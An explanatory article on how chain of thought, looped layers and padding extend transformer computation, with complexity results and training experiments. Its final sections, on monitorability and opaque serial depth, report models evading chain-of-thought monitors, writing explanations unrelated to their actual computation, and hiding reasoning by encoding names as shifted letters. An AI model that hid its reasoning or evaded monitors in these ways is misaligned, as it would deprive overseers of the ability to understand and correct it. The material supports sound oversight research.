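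### Writing steps down

Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A written token becomes part of the input, so its content enters the next pass at the first layer. Each written token can therefore add L layers to the longest chain of dependent steps.

The model has to write the tokens one after another, and each takes a full pass through the layers. It also stores every token's keys and values at every layer so that later tokens can attend to them. For GPT-3 with 16-bit numbers, this takes about 4.7 megabytes per token. Newer models store much less per token, but the total still grows with every token they write.

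What a chain of thought makes possible depends on how its length grows with the input length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, including the cup task |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

To track n swaps of five cups, the model writes the new order after each swap. Each pass only has to find the next swap and apply it to the latest order, so a few layers are enough. To run a computer program, the model can write down every change to the program's memory. It reads a memory cell by attending to the latest change to that cell. With a polynomial number of steps, the model can therefore solve every problem in P, but no others, because each pass takes only polynomial time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and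 Sabharwal, 2024) proves these results for idealized transformers.

The limit for short chains follows from counting the possible texts. If the model writes c log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible texts is only polynomial in n. A threshold circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would have written next, and take the answer from the text that passes. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a chain of thought has to grow faster than log n to solve the cup task or connectivity, if the usual conjectures hold. Short chains can still be useful in practice, because the number of possible texts is far too large for any real circuit to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens.

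Written steps can also replace layers. An L-layer decoder needs a very large representation to compose L functions on long inputs, but Chen, Peng and Wu point out that a single small layer is enough if the model can write intermediate results. In the hospital example, it could write "Tuesday, Hana", then "Tuesday, ward 1", then "Dev", each as one token. Each pass needs only one lookup, and composing L functions takes about L + 1 written tokens.

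### Repeating layers

A looped transformer feeds the output vectors of a block of layers back into the same block. Each repetition uses the same weights, so the model gains depth without gaining parameters. Some designs also have separate layers before and after the loop, which run only once.

Repeating layers can pass far more information from one step to the next than written reasoning does. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, while a vector of 7,168 numbers with 16 bits each can hold about 115,000 bits. Each position also keeps its own vector, so the model can update all positions at once.

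Repeating layers makes doubling possible, and about log n repetitions are enough for the cup task and connectivity. By the earlier formulas, a looped model needs 169 sequential layers to track a million swaps, while a model that writes down the order after each swap needs a million passes. But looping about log n times can't solve every problem in P unless NC = P, while a long enough chain of thought can.

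Repeating a layer takes as much computation as running a new one, but the effect on memory depends on the design. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) tested small looped models that read a whole problem and give one answer. Peak memory stayed the same however many times the block ran, while running time grew in proportion. The stored keys and values for 64 written tokens in a 24-layer model took 2.1 to 3.3 times as much memory as the entire looped block. A looped language model that generates text usually saves less memory, because each repetition stores its own keys and values for every token.

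### Adding blank tokens

A padding token contains no information about the question, but the layers process it like any other token. Attention can bring facts to its position, and the feed-forward network can combine them there. All padding tokens pass through the layers at the same time, so they add no sequential steps. They do add computation, because full attention compares all pairs of tokens.

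*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial amount of padding can solve exactly the problems in TC0. It can't solve more because the circuits that simulate it still have constant depth when the input is polynomially longer. Without padding, a transformer has only n positions for an input of length n, so it isn't clear that it can solve everything in TC0. Padding can provide a position for each gate in a polynomial-size threshold circuit.

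*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that this result depends little on the type of attention or the width, as long as each position has enough memory to store its own position number. Precision matters more, because padded transformers can solve only the problems in AC0 if their precision stays constant as the input grows. AC0 allows gates that compute "and", "or" and "not" but no threshold gates, so it excludes the odd-or-even question.

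Padding is more powerful when combined with looping. Repeating a padded transformer's layers more times adds power in the same way as making a circuit deeper. If the number of repetitions can grow as any fixed power of log n, padded transformers can solve every problem in NC.

Greenblatt's tests with filler text suggest that trained models can also benefit from extra positions. The filler added no sequential steps, but the models may have used the extra positions to recall several possible facts at once.

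### One pointer chain, three methods

The list of eight facts from the first section shows how the methods differ. Suppose each fact sits in a single position, so one layer can do one lookup. The model has to follow four pointers, from A through F, C and H to B.

1. **Chain of thought:** The model writes F, C, H and B. Each pass looks up the name it wrote last.
2. **Looping:** The model runs its layer four times, and the position of the question holds F, then C, then H, then B. With doubling, three repetitions are enough: two extend every fact to four hops, and the third brings A's result to the question. For this scrambled list, doubling requires attention without a causal mask.
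3. **Padding:** Three unknown names lie between A and the answer, so there are 8³ = 512 possible routes. The input gets one blank token for each. At the token for the route "F, C, H", four heads look up where A, F, C and H point, and the feed-forward network checks the first three results against the route. A second layer finds the one token that passes this check and takes the answer, B, from its fourth lookup.

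| Method | Layers in a row, four hops | Layers in a row, eight hops | Extra positions, four hops | Extra positions, eight hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing each name | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Looping, one hop at a time | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Looping with doubling | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Padding | 2 | 2 | 512 | 2,097,152 |

The extra positions for written reasoning don't include the answer, because no later pass has to read it. Padding keeps the model at two layers, but each additional hop requires eight times as many blank tokens. Eight hops require twice as many blank tokens as fit in an input of 1,048,576 tokens.

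### What trained loops learn

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders on a similar pointer task. The facts, given in shuffled order, formed one cycle of 16 nodes, and the models had to follow up to 15 hops. One model repeated a block of four layers eight times. The other had 32 distinct layers, so it had about eight times as many parameters. The table shows how many of five training runs reached at least 80% accuracy at every number of hops.

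| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | 32 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

Both models learned the task, but the looped model did so at a wider range of learning rates. Depth was still necessary, since no model that applied eight or fewer layers in total succeeded at the highest learning rate. On cycles of 32 nodes, the looped model learned the first six hops in one of three runs and at most one hop in the others, while the ordinary model never got past the first hop.

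The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify the intermediate nodes from the vectors inside each model. In the looped model, the nodes on a four-hop route became identifiable one after another, a few layers apart. In the successful ordinary model, the classifiers could identify no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers. The remaining nodes, including the answer, all became identifiable between layers 26 and 30.

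A loop that follows one hop at a time doesn't use the doubling that makes looping efficient in theory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found that looped models trained to track permutations also work step by step. Each repetition extended the correct results by a constant number of positions, which the training setup determined. Models trained on sequences of n permutations with n repetitions advanced one position per repetition, and those trained with n/2 repetitions advanced two. Ordinary models with distinct layers learned a parallel method instead.

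Difficulty in training also differed from difficulty in theory. The looped models learned to track five objects through 60 of their 120 possible orders, but at first failed when all 120 were allowed, although both tasks are among the hardest in NC1. The models succeeded on the larger task after first being trained to combine two permutations.

### Why extra repetitions first help and then harm

Developers can run a looped model more often than they did in training, in the hope that it will solve harder problems. This works only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues trained models to track permutations of four objects, with about eight repetitions for sequences of 32. They then varied the number of repetitions without changing the sequence length:

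| Repetitions | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38% | 69% | 95% | 97% | 91% | 85% | 78% |

After eight repetitions, the models hadn't reached the later positions. More repetitions let them finish, but then began to damage correct results. On a simpler task, addition modulo 60, accuracy fell from 75% at eight repetitions to 5% at 48. Models trained with as many repetitions as permutations were more stable. One set of these models, which tracked all 120 orders of five objects, improved steadily up to 32 repetitions, where accuracy reached 99%.

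Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, derive a similar rise and fall for graph connectivity. They study one attention layer without softmax, a residual connection or a feed-forward network. After t repetitions, its output is

$$H_t=E+\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t}-E\right)$$

The matrix P spreads information from each node to its neighbours, and E treats all pairs of nodes alike. Each repetition triples the number of spreading steps. The learned number γ determines how much of the graph's own structure remains in the output.

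During training with K repetitions, information may not have reached the far ends of every path. The layer reduces its average error by mixing in some of the uniform matrix E, which makes γ slightly smaller than 1. The share of graph structure that remains after K repetitions is

$$\gamma^{(3^K-1)/2}=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\delta}$$

Here δ measures the error that remains after $3^K$ perfect spreading steps, and κ is one less than the average number of separate parts in a training graph.

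If K is 3 and the share is 90%, running the same layer more often reduces the share to 72% after four repetitions, 38% after five and 5% after six. The model misses connections between distant nodes if the layer runs too few times, and treats unconnected nodes as connected if it runs too many. Training with more repetitions brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range of repetitions that work, but it can make training much slower.

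In one experiment, the researchers trained the layer, repeated three times, on graphs of separate four-node paths. With six repetitions, it correctly identified every connection in a graph of two 16-node paths, but it made mistakes with fewer or more repetitions.

### Looped language models at equal training cost

A looped language model can be compared with an ordinary one that has the same number of parameters, the same depth or the same training cost. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues at equal depth. One model ran a block of 12 layers twice, the other had 24 distinct layers, and both were trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting text (a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40). Having fewer parameters to store information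 may have hurt its text prediction more than its reasoning.

Larger looped models also do well for their number of parameters. Ouro, which has up to 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times, competes with ordinary models several times its size after training on 7.7 trillion tokens. But Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, point out that running every layer four times makes training take about four times as much compute. They argue that Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model with about 10 billion parameters.

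Gao and colleagues' own looped model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion for each token. It has 27 distinct layers and runs each one twice before moving on to the next. They compared it with an ordinary 48-layer model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Both trained on 800 billion tokens. Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks was lower at first, but higher from about 600 billion tokens onward. Loopie-style models also did better in all four comparisons with smaller ordinary models, which used 0.15 to 1 billion parameters per token.

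These comparisons match training time rather than computation. By a rough count, Loopie does 1.42 times as much computation per token. It makes up for this by storing fewer layers, which frees memory for larger batches and lets the hardware work more efficiently. The two large models also have similar depths, 54 and 48 layers, so the result isn't strong evidence that much greater depth helps.

Gao and colleagues chose two repetitions because the benefit of further ones shrank quickly compared with that of adding distinct layers. In a smaller version of Loopie, running each layer twice in a row did better than running the whole stack twice, but only after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

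### Adding a loop to a trained model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so some researchers add loops to existing models. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested this with Qwen models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each looped model and an otherwise identical unlooped copy on the same data. The loops repeated a quarter of the layers, so each token took about 1.25 times as much compute. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

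| Parameters | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model gained, and the differences for the two larger ones could be due to chance. The 4-billion-parameter model had room to improve, since the unlooped 9-billion-parameter model scored up to 13 points higher on the same benchmarks. One method of adding a loop to the 4-billion-parameter model after it had learned to reason lowered its accuracy on a broader set of tests from 60.3% to 51.0%.

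Sukthanker and Cameron also asked whether the smallest model could use the extra computation better without a loop, for example by writing longer answers. The looped model still scored higher, 48.0% against 45.1%. But a simple rule that ended the reasoning early enough to leave room for an answer helped more than the loop, raising the unlooped model's accuracy from 44% to 54% with no extra computation per token. When both models used this rule, the looped model kept a smaller lead, 57.3% against 54.8%.

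Most of the experiments trained these loops on at most half a billion tokens, while earlier successful conversions of models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters used about 50 to 84 billion. Loops might therefore help the larger models after much longer training.

### How much work can happen between written tokens

Researchers and developers read chains of thought to find out how a model reached an answer or whether it planned something harmful. Fixed depth is one reason this can work. If a task takes more dependent steps than one pass allows, the model has to put some intermediate results into the text. Repeating layers weakens this argument because it allows more steps between one written token and the next.

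*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations in its computation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. Adding four numbers, for example, has a depth of two, because two pairs can be added at the same time and their sums added afterwards. The paper's method gives upper limits on this depth, since there may be a shorter way to compute the same result. For the Gemma 3 models, the limits range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

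The next table shows how the measure grows in different designs, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its steps as text | L(log n + log d) |
| Model with recurrent layers | (L + n) log d |
| Transformer that feeds back m unreadable vectors instead of words | mL(log n + log d) |
| Model with unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | No limit in terms of L, n and d |

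Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for ordinary transformers:

$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+17\right)$$

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 1,048,576 tokens, this gives 5,340. Running all the layers twice would double it to 10,680, and feeding back unreadable vectors 1,000 times would raise it to 5.34 million. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000. Running the layers twice therefore keeps a model comparable with an ordinary deep one, but long reasoning in unreadable vectors puts it far above that range.

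A model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts many tokens at once and revises them in up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque serial depth is only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the drafts. If they can't, it is roughly 48 times as high in the worst case, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

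This question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reported that part of the model uses looped layers. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the method until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra's depth could still be two or three times that of OpenAI's models just before it.

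Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease". Greater depth may have contributed, but Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Training can also change how much a model writes down and how clearly.

### Why necessary steps can still be misleading

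Even if a model has to write something to solve a task, the text may not faithfully describe how it did so. The depth limit applies only to work that doesn't fit into a single pass, so a model can do shorter work without writing it down, then write an explanation that played no part in the answer. As models manage more in a single pass, they can do this on harder tasks. After Astra's release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

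The text also doesn't have to mean what it appears to mean. In the pointer example, a model could shift each name to the next letter of the alphabet, writing "G, D, I, C" instead of "F, C, H, B". The chain would work equally well, because each pass could undo the shift before the next lookup. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, in theory, a transformer could hide its reasoning undetectably in ordinary text.

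Models first learn to predict text that people wrote, so they tend to use words in their usual sense. Later training that rewards only correct answers can weaken this tendency. The version of opaque serial depth that Sheffield and colleagues propose counts a chain of thought as readable even if it becomes garbled during training, so that developers can calculate the measure before training begins. A low value therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through text, but not that people can understand the text.

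A written result can also be accurate even if the text doesn't show how the model found it. Every written token gives the model another position for parallel computation, as padding does, and none of that computation has to appear in the text.

Tests suggest that models have more trouble hiding their reasoning when they need the written steps to do a task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments on tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. The models struggled to evade a monitor and still perform well, even when researchers tried to get them to do so. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors, mostly when testers instructed them to, but suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning.
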